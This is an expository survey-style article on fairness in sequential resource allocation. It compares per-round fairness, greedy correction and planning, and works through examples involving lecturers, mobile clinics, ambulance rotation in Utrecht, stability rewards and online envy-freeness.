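# Myopic and non-myopic fairness in sequential resource allocation

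## Fairness in one round and fairness over many rounds

Sequential resource allocation means dividing goods, services or burdens among several recipients over a series of rounds, with each round settled before the next begins. A food bank must send out each delivery of perishable food the day it arrives. A university assigns courses to its lecturers every semester. A city repeatedly decides at which bases its ambulances will wait. In each case, one can ask whether a single decision was fair or whether the year as a whole was fair, and the answers often differ. An allocator who cares about the year can make each decision as fair as possible by itself, correct past imbalances along the way, or plan ahead, which may mean accepting some unfairness now for fairer totals later.

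Most of the models have the same skeleton. In the version that Yang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees*, use, there are $n$ agents (the recipients) and $T$ rounds. One item arrives in each round, and the allocator sees what it would be worth to each agent: $v_i^t$ is the value of round $t$'s item to agent $i$. The allocator then hands it over irrevocably, so nobody can reclaim it next week when a needier claimant turns up. Utility, meaning the benefit an agent gets, adds up over rounds. If $x_i^t$ is the share of item $t$ that goes to agent $i$, the agent's running total is

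$$U_i^t=\sum_{s=1}^{t} v_i^s x_i^s .$$

In some models, the allocator has less information. Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia (2022), in *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, study an allocator that commits to an allocation before it learns the utilities. For example, a network operator decides which files to store close to its users before knowing what they will request.

Adding up utilities over time is a strong assumption because it ignores when they are received. A household that eats double rations in June and nothing in July has the same total as one that eats normally in both months. *Temporal Fair Division* (2026) addresses this concern by requiring running totals to be fair after every arrival. Most work on items that arrive over time checks fairness only once, after the last item has been allocated, as *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of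 Items* (2026) notes.

### Ignoring the past and ignoring the future

Per-round fairness judges one round's allocation alone. Horizon fairness judges each agent's total or average over the whole period. Si Salem and his co-authors write the two side by side (their name for the first is slot-fairness). Let $u_t$ be the list of utilities that the agents receive in round $t$, and $F$ any measure of how fair such a list is. Then

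$$\text{per-round: } \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}F(u_t) \qquad\qquad \text{horizon: } F\!\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t\right).$$

The formulas differ only in whether one averages before or after applying $F$. The second averages first, so a person's good rounds can offset their bad ones, which is not possible in the first.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, give a small example in which fairness in each round leads to unfairness over many rounds. In each round, one of Alice and Bob gets a cake and the other gets a donut. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and the donut at 0.5, while Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the allocator maximizes the lower of their two utilities in each round. The lower utility is 0.3 if Alice gets the donut and 0.2 if Bob does, so Alice gets it every round. After ten rounds, she has a total of 5 and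 Bob has 3. An allocator that applied the same test to the running totals would have switched the donut between them, giving it to Alice six times and Bob four times, and each would have 3.8.

That repair is an instance of greedy correction, in which the allocator looks at the past totals and picks whichever option makes them fairest now, without considering later rounds. Kumar and Yeoh reserve the word "myopic" for rules that ignore the past, but it fits greedy correction just as well, since greedy correction ignores the future. One example is PACE, the algorithm that Yang and colleagues propose. It assigns each item to the agent with the largest ratio $v_i^t/U_i^{t-1}$, that is, the agent whose total would grow by the largest proportion. *Greedy-Based Online Fair Allocation with Adversarial Input*, an earlier paper by Yang, Liao and Kroer (2023), explains where the ratio comes from. Suppose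 the allocator wants to maximize the product of everybody's totals at the end of the present round, which is equivalent to maximizing the sum of their logarithms. Giving the item to agent $i$ raises that sum by $\log(1+v_i^t/U_i^{t-1})$, so the largest ratio gives the largest increase, and the calculation uses no information about later rounds.

Readers should therefore check which of the two kinds of myopia each paper discusses before concluding that a paper criticizing myopic fairness contradicts one praising a myopic rule.

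How much past rounds should count is also disputed. If Alice is the only participant for ten rounds and Bob joins in the eleventh, an allocator that counts every past round in full may give Bob nearly everything until he has caught up. Alice could reasonably object, since her earlier allocations took nothing from anyone else. Kumar and Yeoh respond by gradually reducing the weight of older rounds.

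Planning means choosing today's allocation by its expected effect on the final totals, using knowledge or forecasts of later rounds. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) compares all three approaches on one example. Over four semesters, one lecturer has taught 8.5 courses and another 3.5. Three more courses need a teacher this semester and three more the next, when the first lecturer will be unavailable and the second must teach them all. The score is one minus the ratio of the gap between the two loads to the number of courses taught so far. Splitting this semester's courses evenly is perfectly fair for the semester alone but leads to a final score of 0.89. Greedy correction gives all three to the second lecturer to close as much of the gap as possible this semester. The second lecturer then finishes with 9.5 courses against 8.5, for a score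 of 0.94. A planner who knows about the absence gives the first lecturer half a course this semester, so both finish with nine and the score is 1.

If the department split every semester evenly from then on, with no absences, the gap of five courses would never close. The score in this example would still rise to about 0.9 after ten semesters, but only because the total in the denominator keeps growing.

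### Three welfare functions

A welfare function turns a list of final totals $U_1,\dots,U_n$ into one number to maximize. Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off agent,

$$W_{\text{egal}}=\min_i U_i ,$$

and maximizing it is called max-min fairness. Nash welfare is the product

$$W_{\text{Nash}}=\prod_i U_i ,$$

whose maximization goes by the name of proportional fairness in networking. Some authors take the $n$-th root of the product, which leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Both belong to the alpha-fair family, or sit at its edge:

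$$W_\alpha=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\displaystyle\sum_i U_i^{\,1-\alpha} & \alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\neq 1\\[2mm] \displaystyle\sum_i\log U_i & \alpha=1.\end{cases}$$

$\alpha$-fairness is total utility at $\alpha=0$, ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does at $\alpha=1$, and approaches max-min fairness as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Chen and Hooker (2021) explain in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* that a small gain to a worse-off agent $i$ offsets a loss $(U_j/U_i)^\alpha$ times as large to a better-off agent $j$. If $j$ has four times the utility of $i$, this ratio is 1 at $\alpha=0$, 4 at $\alpha=1$ and 16 at $\alpha=2$.

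They criticize the $\alpha$-fairness family for two reasons. First, $\alpha$ has no meaning outside the formula, so it is hard to choose a value for a hospital or a power grid. Second, when $\alpha \geq 1$, an equal split can score no better than an extreme one. For example, totals of 1 and 1 have the same Nash welfare (the $\alpha=1$ case) as totals of 0.01 and 100.

### An example with two items

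Suppose agent A has 0 so far and agent B has 0.5. Today's item is worth 1 to either of them. Tomorrow's item will be worth 1 to A and nothing to B. The allocator can't split an item, and wants to maximize egalitarian welfare.

Per-round fairness does not determine who should get today's item, since one agent will get 1 and the other 0 either way. Greedy correction gives it to A, because that makes the totals (1, 0.5), with a minimum of 0.5, while giving it to B would make them (0, 1.5), with a minimum of 0. Tomorrow only A has any use for the new item, so the totals end at (2, 0.5). A planner who anticipates this gives today's item to B, leaving A with nothing until tomorrow, and the totals end at (1, 1.5). This raises the final minimum from 0.5 to 1, and total utility is 2.5 either way.

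All of this depends on tomorrow's item turning up. Say that it does so with probability $p$.

| Today's item goes to | Totals if tomorrow's item comes | Totals if it doesn't | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (greedy correction) | (2, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B (planning on the second item) | (1, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | $p$ |

Helping B today has the higher expected minimum only when $p$ exceeds 1/2. Below that, a planner who knows $p$ makes the same choice as greedy correction, so planning with an accurate forecast is never worse than greedy correction on average. Planning with a bad forecast can be worse. For example, a planner who expects tomorrow's item to arrive when its true probability is 0.2 will help B today, which gives an expected minimum of 0.2 instead of a certain 0.5 and leaves A with nothing four times in five.

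The threshold is one half because B starts with one half. If B instead starts with $b$, anywhere between 0 and 1, greedy correction secures a minimum of $b$ and the gamble yields $p$, so the gamble is better when $p>b$. Even a gamble that will probably fail is worth taking when B starts with almost nothing, but when B starts with 0.9, the allocator should gamble only if it is more than 90% sure of success.

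The threshold also depends on the attitude to risk implicit in the chosen formula. With Nash welfare as a product, the break-even probability is again 1/2. With the square root of the product, it rises to about 0.76. With the sum of logarithms, the gamble is acceptable only if success is certain, because the logarithm of a zero total is minus infinity. The three versions give the same ranking of outcomes that are known for sure and differ only over gambles, which is easy to overlook when applying a formula designed for a known future to an uncertain one.

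### Equality, waste and envy

Some measures depend only on how equal the totals are. The simplest is the gap between the best-off and the worst-off agent. The Gini coefficient, familiar from income statistics, averages the differences between all pairs and scales them by the mean. As with the welfare functions above, moving utility from a richer agent to a poorer one without reversing their order never makes the score worse, a property economists call the Pigou–Dalton condition. Unlike those functions, these measures can get worse when one agent gains and nobody loses.

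In the two-item example, the totals on the second day of greedy correction are (1, 0.5). Giving A the new item would widen the gap from 0.5 to 1.5, so an allocator minimizing the gap would discard it. Egalitarian welfare is 0.5 whether A gets the item or it is discarded, while Nash welfare doubles from 0.5 to 1 if A gets it. Minimizing inequality can therefore require waste, and egalitarian welfare can be the same with or without it. When everyone's total is above zero, discarding an item always gives lower Nash welfare than giving it to someone who values it.

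Lodi, Olivier and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare*, treat fairness as equality. Their unfairness function must equal zero exactly when all benefits are equal, and they note that this makes giving everybody nothing perfectly fair. To prevent this, they limit how inefficient any round's allocation may be. Philosophers call the problem levelling down, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) points out that strict egalitarians accept it because they value equality even if some people lose and nobody gains. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, object to equality measures for a different reason, which is that redistribution among millionaires can improve the score as much as redistribution that helps the very poor. That seems a good reason not to treat equality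 as the whole of fairness, but measuring the gap is sensible in the lecturers' case, where somebody has to teach every course and there is little to waste.

Leximax is the standard fix for the egalitarian measure's indifference. It first makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on, so it uses leftover resources that plain max-min fairness could leave idle.

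Envy compares bundles through one agent's own eyes. If $A_i$ is the bundle of agent $i$ and $v_i(\cdot)$ that agent's valuation, then $i$'s envy of $j$ is $v_i(A_j)-v_i(A_i)$ whenever that is positive. When items come whole some envy is often unavoidable, since one painting cannot hang in two houses. The usual relaxation is EF1, envy-freeness up to one item: for every pair, some item $e$ in $j$'s bundle satisfies

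$$v_i(A_i)\ \ge\ v_i(A_j\setminus\{e\}).$$

Allocations can satisfy EF1 in every round and still fail it overall, as the example of Alice and Bob's desserts shows. If Alice always gets the donut, which Bob values at 0.5, and Bob always gets the cake, which he values at 0.3, he envies her by 0.2 in each round, but removing her one donut eliminates the envy. After two rounds, Bob's cakes are worth 0.6 to him and Alice's donuts are worth 1, so removing one donut is still enough. After three rounds, his cakes are worth 0.9 to him, but her donuts are worth 1 even with one removed, and the cumulative allocation fails EF1 from then on.

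### Comparing a policy with hindsight

Planning requires information that an allocator may not have, so theorists compare policies with the best result achievable in hindsight. A policy's competitive ratio is the worst-case fraction of that result that it achieves without knowing the future. *Competitive Analysis for Online Fair Division under Multiple Fairness Notions* (Chen and Tan, 2026) defines it this way for EF1 and several related notions. In the two-item example, greedy correction achieves 0.5 and the best hindsight result is 1, so the fraction is one half. If B's head start is only 0.01, greedy correction achieves 0.01 and the best hindsight result is still 1. Because the head start can be arbitrarily small, egalitarian greedy correction with indivisible items has a competitive ratio of zero.

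Regret is a difference instead of a fraction. The version in Si Salem and colleagues is

$$\sup_{u_1,\dots,u_T}\left\{F_\alpha\!\left(\frac1T\sum_t u_t(x_\star)\right)-F_\alpha\!\left(\frac1T\sum_t u_t(x_t)\right)\right\},$$

where $F_\alpha$ is an alpha-fair objective, $x_t$ is what the policy chose in round $t$, $x_\star$ is the best single allocation to have kept throughout, and the supremum runs over every sequence of utilities that an adversary might pick. They prefer regret because a policy that reaches, say, half of the best Nash welfare need not have any of the properties that made Nash welfare attractive, whereas a policy whose regret shrinks to zero matches its benchmark exactly in the long run.

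The benchmark is weaker, though, because it must make the same choice in every round. With the two indivisible items, the egalitarian allocator's best constant choice is to give A everything, which ends at (2, 0.5). Greedy correction ends there too, so it matches the fixed benchmark but falls half a unit short of the planner.

The price of fairness measures what a fairness objective costs in total utility:

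$$\frac{\text{largest possible total}-\text{total under the fair allocation}}{\text{largest possible total}} .$$

Horizon fairness often sacrifices less efficiency than per-round fairness, but not always. Si Salem and colleagues argue that it sacrifices less because an allocator free to balance things over time can make more efficient choices. In ten rounds of cake and donuts, however, the egalitarian per-round rule happens to reach the largest possible total of 8, split 5 and 3. The egalitarian horizon solution gives 3.8 each, for a total of 7.6, which is 5% below the maximum.

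### Assumptions that decide the results

The fairness an allocator can guarantee depends largely on what it knows about future arrivals. It may have no information about what will arrive next, or it may know everything in advance, as when deliveries or projects follow a published schedule. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2024) studies the informed case because no algorithm can guarantee an EF1 allocation of goods without advance information. Other allocators know only a summary, such as each agent's total value for all the items to come.

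Not knowing the next item matters less if future items resemble past ones. Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of arrivals: stationary ones, drawn independently from one unchanging distribution; random ones that drift or follow seasons; and adversarial ones, which may be as unhelpful as possible. In a long stationary sequence, an agent who misses out today will see similar items again. Greedy correction does so badly in the two-item example because B has no such second chance.

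How much fairness can gain from having many rounds depends on whether the allocator can split the goods. Lodi and colleagues give an example with one indivisible unit per round, worth 2 to one person and 1 to another. A single round cannot give them equal benefits, but three rounds can if the first person gets one unit and the second gets two, for a total benefit of 2 each. They prove that this advantage disappears when the allocator can mix any two feasible allocations in any proportion and benefits are linear in the allocation. The average of the allocations over $T$ rounds is then itself feasible, and using it in a single round gives each person the same benefit they received on average over the $T$ rounds.

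Their theorem assumes that the options and benefits are the same in every round. When values change over time, foresight has value even for divisible goods such as water. If the allocator can split the items in the two-item example, greedy correction levels the totals at 0.75 each today and finishes at (1.75, 0.75). A planner gives A a quarter of today's item and finishes at (1.25, 1.25). The planner's lead is still half a unit and the break-even probability is still 1/2, but the worst outcome is less severe, because A has 0.25 instead of zero if tomorrow's item fails to arrive.

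In every example so far, what agents received earlier does not affect how they value later items. But a loan, a school place or a job may change what its recipient can do with the next one, and how hard those who missed out keep trying. *Equal Improvability* (2022) includes a simulation in which people below an acceptance threshold put in effort to reach it, which changes the population in the next round. In one version, where rejected people improve less, three other fairness rules make the long-run difference between two groups worse. To prevent that, the allocator would need to model how people respond as well as remember the totals.

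## Exact examples in which fairness now costs fairness later

In the simplest repeated problem, the people, the options and each option's value to each person stay the same every round. The allocator knows these values and the number of rounds, so if short-sighted fairness does harm here, a poor forecast is not the cause.

A firm that serves the same clients every day might try to be fair by keeping each day's longest delay as short as possible. *Fair Repetitive Interval Scheduling* (2024) points out that the same client may suffer the longest delay every day. The month is then very unfair to that client, even though each day's schedule is as fair as it can be by this measure. *New Complexity Results for Fair Repetitive Scheduling* (2026) concludes that schedulers should judge fairness over the whole sequence of days, because small daily inequities add up.

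The usual remedy is to take turns. *A Framework for Fair Decision-making Over Time with Time-invariant Utilities* (Lodi, Sankaranarayanan and Wang, 2022) describes a vehicle that picks up several passengers and takes them all to one hub. The passenger who boards first rides longest, and a dispatcher planning a single trip can do little about it. Over many trips, the dispatcher can pick up a different passenger first each time, though this sometimes makes the route slightly longer.

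### Where taking turns helps

Taking turns has no advantage when benefits are linear and the allocator can blend the options within a single round, because one round of the plan's average allocation gives each person the same benefit as the plan gives them per round on average. Lodi and colleagues prove this for any measure of fairness applied to those average benefits. The result also holds under a minimum-efficiency rule, because the total benefit of the average allocation equals the average of the plan's total benefits in each round. Under these conditions, an allocator dividing water or money can find the fairest single round and repeat it, with no need to plan ahead.

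Equality may still be impossible. In another of their examples, the allocator divides one unit among three people, and person 1 also gets three quarters of the benefit of whatever the other two receive. Person 1 therefore always ends up with at least 3/4. The other two have at most one unit between them, so they can't both reach 3/4, and adding more rounds would not change that.

When goods are indivisible, extra rounds can make equality possible, as with the unit worth 2 to one person and 1 to another. Extra rounds can also reduce waste. Suppose the allocator has three indivisible units each round for four people in two pairs, and each unit given to a pair benefits both members by 1. To treat everyone equally in one round, the allocator must give each pair one unit and discard the third. Over two rounds, the allocator can give each pair all three units once, which raises everyone's average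 benefit per round from 1 to 1.5.

### How long perfect equality takes

Lodi and colleagues work out the waiting time for a simple family of problems. The allocator has up to $a$ indivisible units per round, and each unit is worth a whole number $\tau_i$ to person $i$. Let $L$ be the least common multiple of these values. Leaving aside the case where nobody gets anything, perfect equality takes at least

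$$\bar T=\left\lceil \frac1a\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L}{\tau_i}\right\rceil$$

rounds. Everybody's total must be the same number, and that number must be a multiple of every $\tau_i$, so it is at least $L$. Person $i$ needs $L/\tau_i$ units to get there, and the allocator hands out at most $a$ units per round. For values of 2 and 1 with one unit per round, $L$ is 2 and the formula gives 1 + 2 = 3 rounds.

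The wait grows quickly. If three people value each unit at 7, 8 and 9, then $L$ is 504, and they need 72, 63 and 56 units, which takes 191 rounds. But giving each person one unit takes only three rounds and leaves them with 7, 8 and 9, which most people would call fair enough.

The allocator can reach equality in $\bar T$ rounds only if some of them are inefficient. With values of 2 and 1, if every round had to produce more than half of the largest possible benefit, every unit would go to the person who values it at 2. A limit on waste that looks harmless in one round can therefore make fairness over the whole period impossible.

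In another example, two people share two options. One option is worth 1 to person 1 and 15/47 to person 2, and the other is worth 15/37 to person 1 and 1 to person 2. Their average benefits are equal only if the allocator chooses the first option in exactly 517 of every 1,109 rounds. No shorter schedule works, because 1,109 is prime. But Lodi and colleagues find that five rounds bring the two benefits within about 13% of each other, and fifteen rounds bring them within 0.1%. At one round a day, fifteen rounds take about two weeks, compared with about three years for exact equality.

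The 2022 framework generalizes this. Let $p_j$ be the share of the $T$ rounds in which the allocator uses option $j$, so each $p_j$ is a multiple of $1/T$. The ideal shares, found by dropping this restriction, give the fairest result that any number of rounds could approach. Rounding them to multiples of $1/T$ changes each by at most $1/T$ and adds at most $C/T$ to the unfairness, where $C$ limits how fast unfairness changes with the shares. The allocator can therefore come within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal in about $C/\varepsilon$ rounds.

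This guarantee is loose. In the 1,109-round example, $C$ is about 1.28, so the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 only after 128 rounds, although 13 are enough. Perfect equality is a poor target for most real allocators because they may not stay in the job for 1,109 rounds.

### Greedy correction that never corrects

If the options never change, it seems natural to skip the planning and just correct the totals as one goes. Lodi and colleagues show that this can fail completely. Their example is abstract, but one can picture a mobile clinic that must spend each week at one of three sites and brings three villages these benefits:

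| Site | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| East | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| West | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

A week at the east site followed by a week at the west site gives every village a total of 1. Suppose the allocator instead uses greedy correction, which means picking the site each week that leaves the smallest gap between the best-off and worst-off villages. In the first week, the hill site leaves a gap of 0.1 and the others leave a gap of 1, so the clinic goes to the hill. It goes there again in the second week, and the totals are then (0.2, 0, 0).

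Under greedy correction, the hill site is used every week. Each further week there widens village 1's lead by 0.1. A week at the east site would widen the gap by at least 0.5, because village 1 would gain 0.5 and village 3 nothing. The west site has the same drawback, with village 2 gaining nothing. After 100 weeks the totals are (10, 0, 0), whereas alternating between east and west would have made them (50, 50, 50). Greedy correction therefore fails even by its own measure, since it produces a gap of 10 when zero was possible. The same happens if a week on the hill gives village 1 any other positive amount below 0.5.

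The greedy allocator goes wrong here because it minimizes a gap measured in absolute units, which is small whenever everyone is poor. Lodi and colleagues write that the greedy choice would be the same for any reasonable measure of unfairness, but that is too strong. The Gini coefficient of (0.1, 0, 0) is 2/3, the highest possible for three villages, while that of (0.5, 1, 0) is 4/9. An allocator greedily minimizing the Gini coefficient would start at the east or west site, go to the other one in the second week, and reach perfect equality.

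A greedy allocator using leximax also finds the good solution. In the first week, every site leaves some village with nothing, so leximax compares the sites by what the second worst-off village gets, which is 0.5 if the clinic goes east or west and nothing if it goes to the hill. In the second week, only the other of the east and west sites raises the minimum above zero. Plain max-min fairness is less reliable because it ranks all three sites equally in the first week. If the allocator breaks such ties in favour of the hill, the clinic again stays there forever.

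However, leximax doesn't make greed safe in general. Egalitarian greed failed in the two-item example because the allocator had no forecast, but it can fail even when the options are the same every week and the allocator knows them all.

Suppose the clinic serves two villages. Each week it can park in one village, which is worth 1 to that village and nothing to the other, or halfway between them, which is worth 0.4 to each. A week at the halfway point always raises the minimum total by 0.4, while a week in one village doesn't raise it when the totals are equal. The greedy egalitarian allocator therefore parks the clinic halfway every week, and both villages have 40 after 100 weeks. Alternating between the villages would have given them 50 each. If the halfway point were worth only 0.01 to each, the greedy allocator would still choose it, and each village would have 1 instead of 50.

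The alternating schedule takes two weeks to help the worst-off village and does nothing for it in the first. An allocator that maximizes the minimum one week at a time will therefore never start alternating. The loss is smaller with Nash welfare. The greedy allocator still begins at the halfway point, because any other choice leaves a product of zero, but once both villages have something, a large gain for one can outweigh a small gain for both. If the halfway point is worth 0.4, the clinic starts alternating by the fourth week at the latest and keeps doing so.

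So the hill example mixes two separate problems. First, the gap measure makes poverty look fair, which replacing the measure fixes. Second, some good schedules pass through a stage that looks like no progress. To find them, the allocator has to look at least two rounds ahead or use a measure that credits the first step.

### One setting for every round

Si Salem and colleagues use a different kind of example to argue that per-round fairness sacrifices a lot of total utility. The allocator chooses a number $x$ between 0 and some limit $x_{\max}$ greater than 1, and must keep it for an even number of rounds. The utilities of agents 1 and 2 are $(1+x,\ 1-x)$ in odd rounds and $(1+x,\ 1+x)$ in even rounds.

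Suppose fairness means proportional fairness, the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. Applied to each round separately and added over an odd and an even round, this gives

$$3\log(1+x)+\log(1-x),$$

which is largest at $x=0.5$. Applied to the averages, it gives something much simpler. Agent 1 averages $1+x$. Agent 2 loses $x$ in odd rounds and gains it back in even ones, so agent 2 averages 1 whatever the allocator does. Horizon fairness therefore raises $x$ all the way to $x_{\max}$.

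Per-round fairness holds agent 1 down to an average of 1.5 and does nothing for agent 2's average. The price of fairness is

$$\frac{(2+x_{\max})-2.5}{2+x_{\max}}=\frac{x_{\max}-0.5}{x_{\max}+2}.$$

This is one half when $x_{\max}=3$ and approaches 1 as $x_{\max}$ grows. The price of fairness is zero for horizon fairness, because it picks the same $x$ as an allocator that only maximizes the total.

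Whether horizon fairness is fairer here depends on the measure. With $x_{\max}=3$, the agents' averages are (4, 1) under horizon fairness and (1.5, 1) under per-round fairness. Nash welfare is higher under horizon fairness, egalitarian welfare is 1 in both cases, and the gap between the agents is six times as wide under horizon fairness. Horizon fairness also makes agent 2 swing between −2 and 4 instead of between 0.5 and 1.5, and an agent who can't borrow against the good rounds might well object to that.

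The loss is large because $x$ must stay the same in every round. If the allocator knows the pattern and can change $x$ between rounds, per-round proportional fairness sets $x$ to 0 in odd rounds, where raising it would hurt agent 2, and to 3 in even rounds, where raising it helps both agents. Applying proportional fairness to the averages gives the same values.

| Objective | $x$ in odd and even rounds | Average of agent 1 | Average of agent 2 | Sum |
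|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-round fairness, fixed $x$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Horizon fairness, fixed $x$ | 3 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Either one, adjustable $x$ | 0 and 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Equality and Nash welfare are thus both highest in the outcome where the two kinds of fairness agree. The example is a good warning for allocators who must commit to one policy for a whole year, such as a fixed tax rate or a fixed priority rule. It is a much weaker warning for those who can adapt. Si Salem and colleagues measure the regret of their own adaptive policy against the same kind of fixed choice.

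### Rotating ambulances

Ambulances are a good practical test because a city can't split one between two bases. Jagtenberg and Mason (2020), in *Improving fairness in ambulance planning by time sharing*, observe that several placements of the fleet may cover nearly the same share of the population but leave out different districts. If the planner always uses the best one, a tiny difference in total coverage determines which districts are left out. They propose dividing the time among several good placements, choosing the fractions to maximize Nash welfare, and apply the method to an ambulance provider in the Netherlands.

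The planner has to decide how to judge one street's week, and average benefit can be misleading. In an example from the 2022 framework, a street's daily benefit is 15 minus the ambulance's travel time in minutes. An ambulance takes 10 minutes to reach street 1 every day, for an average benefit of 5. It reaches street 2 in 1 minute on three days and in 15 minutes on the other four, for an average of 6. Most people would rather live on street 1, so the framework lets planners use other summaries, such as the worst day, a percentile, or the share of days on which an ambulance is close enough. These summaries ignore the order of the days, so they don't suit people who care more about weekends.

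In their ambulance study, Lodi and colleagues divide a city into zones and count the days on which each zone has cover. A zone has cover on a given day if enough ambulances can reach it within a time limit, and densely populated zones need more ambulances than others. Each day's placement must cover at least a set percentage of the zones, and the objective is to minimize the gap between the zones with the most and the fewest days of cover. Crews and managers dislike constant relocation, so the model limits how many ambulances may change base from one day to the next.

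That limit makes the problem much harder because the order of the days now matters. The planner must decide how many times to use each placement and also find an order in which neighbouring days are similar. Suppose a plan uses four placements, A, B, C and D, once each. A is one vehicle move away from each of the others, but B, C and D are two moves away from one another. If only one vehicle may move per day, no order works, even though every placement is acceptable by itself. Lodi and colleagues use one program to propose promising sets of placements and another to search for a workable order.

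The method was applied to Utrecht, with 217 zones, 18 bases, 19 ambulances, a 15-minute limit and a 30-day horizon. The results below are for the case with no effective limit on moves.

| Zones that must have cover each day | Days of cover for the worst-served zone | Average share of zones with cover |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22 of 30 | 95.4% |
| 90% | 23 of 30 | 92.0% |
| 85% | 25 of 30 | 90.5% |

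The gain from rotation is large. No single placement covers all of Utrecht. If one did, the planner could have used it every day and closed the gap entirely. A fixed placement would therefore leave at least one zone without cover for the whole month, compared with 8 days under the rotation in the top row. Judging each day alone would not help the planner choose a placement, because every permitted placement covers some zones but not others, which makes the daily gap the same for all of them.

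The gap measure does less damage here than in the hill example. In each of the Utrecht schedules, some zone had cover on all 30 days, so the only way to narrow the gap was to help the worst-served zone. But going from the top row to the bottom one gives the worst-served zone only three more days of cover, while the city as a whole loses about 320 zone-days out of 6,510.

Limits on moves matter only when they are tight. Allowing 40% of the fleet to change base each day was enough for the full 22 days under the 95% rule. At 30%, the best schedule the program found gave the worst-served zone 15 days, and at 20% or less it found no schedule within its 20-minute limit. On artificial cities with 400 zones, the worst-served zone averaged 23 days of cover when half the fleet could move and 6 when a tenth could. Some of that loss may be due to the time limit, because the program often failed to prove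 that its schedules under tight move limits were the best possible.

Lodi and colleagues show that rotating is far better than keeping a fixed allocation, but they did not run greedy correction on these cities. A dispatcher who each morning favoured the zones with the fewest days of cover might have done nearly as well as the planner.

### Paying for every change

Bampis, Escoffier and Mladenovic (2018), in *Fair resource allocation over time*, reward stable allocations instead of limiting changes. They consider indivisible resources whose values change from round to round. Their objective sums the utility of each round's worst-off agent and adds a reward of $K$ for every resource that stays with the same agent from one round to the next.

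In their example, two agents share four resources over three rounds, both agents value each resource equally, and $K$ is 1.

| Resource | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The fairest split in rounds 1 and 3 gives resources 2 and 4 to one agent and 1 and 3 to the other. In round 2, it gives 1 and 2 to one agent and 3 and 4 to the other. Using the fairest split in every round requires moving two resources and then moving them back. Bampis and colleagues show that moving only resource 1 scores higher. Keeping 1 and 2 together throughout and moving nothing scores higher still.

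| Plan | Sum of the worst-off utilities | Reward for stability | Score | Agents' totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest split in each round | 17 | 4 | 21 | 18 and 17 |
| Only resource 1 moves | 16 | 6 | 22 | 19 and 16 |
| Nothing moves | 15 | 8 | 23 | 18 and 17 |

Each agent's total is the same in the top and bottom rows. The moves in the top row only make individual rounds more even, so an allocator who cared about horizon fairness would have no reason to make them, even if they were almost free.

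Finding the best plan can be hard even when each round is trivial on its own. Suppose there are two agents, and in each round two resources are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. The fair split for that round gives each agent one of the two valuable resources. But if $K$ is so large that moving resources is never worthwhile, the allocator must choose one permanent division that separates as many of these pairs as possible. This is the Maximum Cut problem, which is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any efficient method to solve every case.

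A simple short-sighted rule still secures at least half of the best score possible with full knowledge of the future, provided the allocator can compute each round's fairest split exactly. The rule keeps the previous round's allocation unless the current round's fairest split would give the worst-off agent more than $Kn$, the most that stability can earn between two rounds with $n$ resources. Bampis and colleagues also give a method for allocators who know the future, but over long horizons its guarantee is no better.

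The guarantee no longer holds if some agents can't receive some resources in some rounds. Suppose there is one resource and neither of two agents values it, so only the stability reward matters. The allocator gives it to one agent, and in the next round only the other is eligible. The allocator earns nothing, while one who knew this in advance would have earned $K$, so no rule that ignores the future can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score. Knowing one round ahead restores a guarantee, though a weaker one of about one sixth of the best score.

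## Dividing items that arrive one at a time

Unlike an ambulance service, a food bank can't plan a month ahead, because it doesn't know what donors will bring. The staff must decide which charity gets today's pallet of frozen fish without knowing what they will have for the others tomorrow.

A modest kind of fairness, envy-freeness up to one item (EF1), is easy to achieve when all the items are available at once. In round-robin, agents take turns picking their favourite remaining item. Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, explain why this always gives an EF1 allocation. An agent never envies anyone who picks later. An agent may envy someone who picks earlier, but that envy disappears if the earlier agent's first pick is set aside, because the later agent then chooses before the earlier one in every round. If no item is worth more than 1 to anybody,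 envy is therefore at most 1, however many items there are.

This is impossible when items arrive one at a time. Aleksandrov and Walsh (2020) point out in *Online Fair Division* that an agent's favourite item may not have arrived yet and may never come. Some envy will then build up, and the important question is how fast it grows.

### Giving each item to a random agent

*How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time* (Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2018) defines envy as vanishing if the largest envy between any two agents, divided by the number of items $T$, goes to zero as $T$ grows. Envy may keep rising, as long as it rises more slowly than $T$. Each agent's value for an item lies between 0 and 1, and an adversary picks these values after seeing who received all the earlier items.

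The simplest rule ignores the values and gives each item to an agent chosen at random. Benadè and his co-authors prove that the adversary's best reply is to make every item worth 1 to everybody. The gap between any two agents then follows a random walk that rises by 1 with probability $1/n$, falls by 1 with probability $1/n$, and otherwise stays the same. Each step has variance $2/n$, so after $T$ items the gap has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2T/n}$. Taking the maximum over all pairs adds a logarithmic factor under the square root, so the expected maximum envy is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log T/n}$.

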